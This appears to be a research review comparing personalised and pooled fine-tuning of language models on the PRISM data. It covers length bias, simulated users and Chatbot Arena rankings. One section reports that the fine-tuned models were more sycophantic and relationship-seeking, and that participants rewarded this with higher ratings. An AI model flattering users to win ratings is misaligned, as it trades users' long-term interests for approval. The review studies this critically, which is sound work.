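Pooled fine-tuning achieved three-quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. The remaining difference of about 1.5 points was statistically significant. The difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the final rankings did not differ significantly.

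Personal information may not explain all of the 1.5-point gain, because the personalised version also had more trainable parameters and a different training objective. Comparing it with a version that used another participant's tokens would have shown whether the gain depended on people having their own tokens or just on having any, but none of the four models was tested this way. The gain is also an average, so everyone could have gained 1.5 points, or one person in ten could have gained 15 and the rest nothing.

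The experiment has no full-information benchmark, because nobody knows what the best possible answer for each participant would have been. It therefore can't show how much of the possible benefit either method achieved.

The prompted model's poor result is weak evidence about prompting in general, because the researchers used small models and hadn't optimised the prompts. The content of the prompt also mattered. Versions with the GPT-4o profile had an average rating of 59, compared with 52 for those with only demographic facts.

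### Longer and more flattering answers

The fine-tuned models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being a participant's first choice. The table compares the fine-tuned models with the generic model before and after the researchers adjusted for length.

| Model | Odds of first choice | Adjusted for length | Rating | Adjusted for length |
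|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 1.46 times | 1.14 times | +5.8 | +3.3 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 1.31 times | 1.02 times | +4.3 | +2.5 |

Kirk and colleagues take the personalised model's remaining lead over the generic model as a sign that individual data has benefits beyond making the text longer. But the personalised model's ratings lead over the pooled model halves to 0.7 points, and the two models' odds of finishing first in the final ranking become identical, at 1.19 times the generic model's odds.

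The adjustment may also remove some of the real benefit, because a longer answer may contain more useful information and people may talk for longer to a model they already like.

To see what else had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 grade the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the other two on sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. They scored 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking, which includes claiming shared experiences with the user, and 0.46 higher on how specific their answers were.

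Among answers of equal length, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point scored on specificity, 2.25 higher for each point on sycophancy and 1.1 higher for each point on relationship-seeking. If these associations are causal, the fine-tuned models gained about 2.2 rating points by being more specific and 1.1 by being more sycophantic.

More specific answers are probably a real improvement, but flattery may please people for an hour and harm them over months. The experiment didn't measure long-term effects. A provider that treats ratings as utility will count flattery as a success, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't correct that mistake.

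### Being asked and being inferred about

After the trials, the participants judged six ways for a model to learn their preferences. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average their ratings of how useful the method would be, how much control it would leave the user and how comfortable the user would feel.

| Source of information | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Written instructions from the user | 76 |
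| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 36 |

People preferred the first two methods, in which they deliberately state or show what they want, rating them 74.2 on average, compared with 52.5 for the other four. The least popular methods lower the second average considerably, though, and chat history scored only 12 points below written instructions. Participants thought using chat history would be nearly as useful but would leave them with less control. All of them had twice volunteered for paid studies that involved rating things, so they may object less than most people to being asked what they want.

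Participants' behaviour was also a poor substitute for asking them which model was best. The researchers recorded which model each person replied to first and how much they wrote to each model. These signals matched the person's stated choice of best model only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

### Simulated users in the same experiment

The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographics, their description of their values and their written instructions for a model. In one version it ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations before ranking them.

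Real people aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the ratings they had given the same conversations. The participant's favourite was the same by both measures in 68.8% of trials. The simulated user that read the real conversations picked the participant's favourite in 40.1% of trials, and the one that held its own conversations did so in 32.3%. Random guessing would be right in 25%.

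Both versions nevertheless reproduced the models' overall popularity almost exactly, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. This requires no information about individuals. A simulated user that picked models at random, with the same frequencies as the participants' first choices, would reproduce the models' popularity exactly but match a given person's favourite only 26% of the time.

Always predicting that participants would rank the personalised model first would have been about as accurate as using the simulated user that held its own conversations. The model's odds of finishing first imply that participants ranked it first in about a third of trials.

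Simulated users can also rank models in the wrong order overall when the difference is small. The simulated users given the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that personal data made the model slightly worse.

The simulated users had biases. The version that held its own conversations preferred the model listed first in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in 7.2%, although the order was random. Real participants preferred them in 24.1% and 28.6% of trials. Simulated users also tended to discuss general policy questions such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues note that more advanced simulation methods exist, so users simulated with better models or methods may behave more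 like real people.

### What six conversations reveal about one person

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined how much the original PRISM ratings reveal about individuals. They measured 12 features of each opening answer, including its length, use of lists and relevance to the message. They then estimated how strongly each feature affected the ratings, comparing only answers to the same message.

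Length had the largest effect on ratings, even though the models were instructed to keep their answers under 50 words. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.6 points higher. People also rated relevant answers higher and refusals lower.

People differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23 times the usual spread of a person's ratings, with a standard deviation across people of 0.17 on the same scale. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, all else being equal.

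Those people are hard to identify. The researchers split each person's conversations randomly into two halves and estimated the person's weights from each. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. The differences may still be real, because correlations were also very low (0.044 for length) when the researchers simulated people whose tastes differed by the estimated amounts. A provider would need roughly 130 conversations with each person, or 65 in each half, to raise that correlation to 0.5, according to the standard formula for how reliability grows with the length of a test.

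With a median of six conversations per person, personal information hardly improved predictions. A pooled model put 65.8% of answer pairs in the right order. The table shows how various additions changed that percentage.

| Addition to the pooled model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The person's comments about length and formatting in other conversations | +0.13 |
| How the person had rated the same language models before | +0.13 |
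| Similarity of the answer to the person's written wishes | +0.06 |
| The person's own weights on the features | −0.02 |
| The person's stated priorities, applied to the features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
| A more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

In 10,000 pairs, using the best personal information corrected 13 mistakes, while using the better pooled model corrected 111. The researchers compared 12 sources of information without correcting for the number of comparisons, so even those 13 corrections may be partly luck. Personal weights slightly improved predictions of the exact scores, but a provider choosing between two answers only needs to know which scores higher.

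### Abstract priorities and concrete requests

PRISM participants stated their preferences in a survey and also rated answers. Chen and colleagues measured attributes of the answers from their text and found little connection between the stated preferences and the ratings. For example, people who said factual answers were especially important didn't clearly give higher ratings to answers with more names and numbers.

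The text measures were part of the problem, since names and numbers barely affected how factual an answer seemed to readers. The researchers therefore also used other participants' opinions, and found that people who considered an attribute important did tend to favour the language models that others saw as strong on it. So stated priorities reflect something people want, but the provider can't learn from them which features of the text produce it.

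Comments about particular answers were more useful. After each conversation, participants wrote what had been good, bad or missing, and the researchers searched these comments for requests about length. For someone who had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, the fitted model would lower the weight on length by about 6.2 points, enough to cancel the average reward of 5.6. Requests from earlier conversations alone also predicted later ratings. People's relative priorities among the survey's seven attributes had no detectable link to how they rated length.

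The search found only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader identified, so better text analysis could probably find more of them in the same comments. Asking new users how long they like answers to be may also work, but the researchers didn't test this. Their participants had already seen several answers when they commented, and people may not know what length they like until they have seen some.

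### Evidence that individuals differ more

Data from Chatbot Arena seems to show much larger differences between people. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of 115 users who had cast at least 25 votes, then correlated each user's ranking with the overall one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner takes points from the loser.

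The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. But the Bradley–Terry result is probably mostly noise. Users averaged 59 prompts each, so each of the 20 models took part in only about six of a typical user's votes. If everyone agreed about two models, and the better one won 60% of its votes and the other 40%, the better one would have more wins after six votes each only 67% of the time.

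Bradley–Terry is especially unstable with so few votes. For example, it can't give a finite score to a model that has won every comparison. Both methods also used the same votes, so users' tastes can't explain why one gave 0.04 and the other 0.43.

The Elo result is more compatible with real differences between people, but noise lowers that correlation too. A split-half test like that of Chen and colleagues would help tell the two apart. If two halves of one person's votes agree with each other no better than with the overall ranking, there is no evidence that the person needs their own ranking.

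Gârbacea and colleagues found that users' topics and writing style helped predict their rankings. Compared with giving everyone the average ratings, prediction error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry ratings. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the model designs that worked best for the same 18 users they tested the predictions on.

Even if the effect is real, it may come from differences in what people ask about. A programmer and a novelist can need different models even if they agree on what makes a good answer to any question either of them asks.

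Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that users who seem satisfied may not know what they are missing, because they have never tried a personalised model. In PRISM-X, people tried a personalised model alongside a pooled one, and on average they liked the personalised model only slightly more. But Gârbacea also argues that averages hide people with minority tastes, and the average results from PRISM-X could be hiding such people.

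The same paper argues that personalisation doesn't require exhaustive data. A model can learn from a few examples, especially if it was trained to adapt quickly, and a provider can choose its questions strategically. As evidence, Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. The PRISM results don't contradict this, because the participants chose their own messages and nobody selected the comparisons for what they would reveal. Six conversations built around well-chosen comparisons could reveal more about a person's preferences than six on topics the person happened to pick.

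### Why the personal gain was so small

Too little data is part of the explanation. Six conversations are too few to estimate reliably how much one person values length, let alone a dozen other features. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also describes PRISM as too small for modelling individuals. But more data doesn't always help. On Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found almost no gain from personal weights, even among users who had compared at least 200 pairs.

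A weak method is less likely to be the main reason. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three data sets, and a reward model based on the same approach as PRISM-X was the most accurate on all three. Those data sets had thousands of comparisons per user, and two used artificial users. Where users strongly disagreed, the best and worst methods differed by as much as 36%. The approach can therefore learn individual tastes if they are strong enough and the data is plentiful. Chen and colleagues also found little benefit on PRISM with several quite different methods. However, PRISM-X tested only one design, and other settings might have worked better.

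Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be partly personalised, because people choose what to ask. In the PRISM data, length mattered more after long messages and in conversations about controversial topics. A pooled model can learn such patterns from the message without data on who wrote it. If this were the main explanation, the personalised model should have had a larger lead in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where the pooled model had no training examples. The researchers found no significant difference in this lead between topics, although small differences would have been hard to detect.

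Agreement between users probably explains why pooled fine-tuning worked so well. Dong and colleagues point out that personalisation can raise a pooled model's accuracy only up to the rate at which people are consistent with themselves. On a set of Reddit summaries, each of the five busiest annotators agreed with the majority's choice 81% to 87% of the time. If people are at most 90% consistent, as the researchers expect, personalisation could add at most three to nine points over a model that always predicts the majority's choice.

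The gap looks larger in PRISM. In the follow-up, people's ratings and rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs, while the best pooled model for the original data predicted about 67%. The 12-point gap is only a rough guide because the figures come from different tasks. Part of it is probably quality that everyone recognises but the pooled model still misses, since improving that model helped far more than adding personal information. The rest may be individual taste that six conversations are too few to reveal. Separating the two would require several people to judge the same answers, and some of them to do so twice. In PRISM, people almost never judged the same answers as anyone else because they wrote their own messages.
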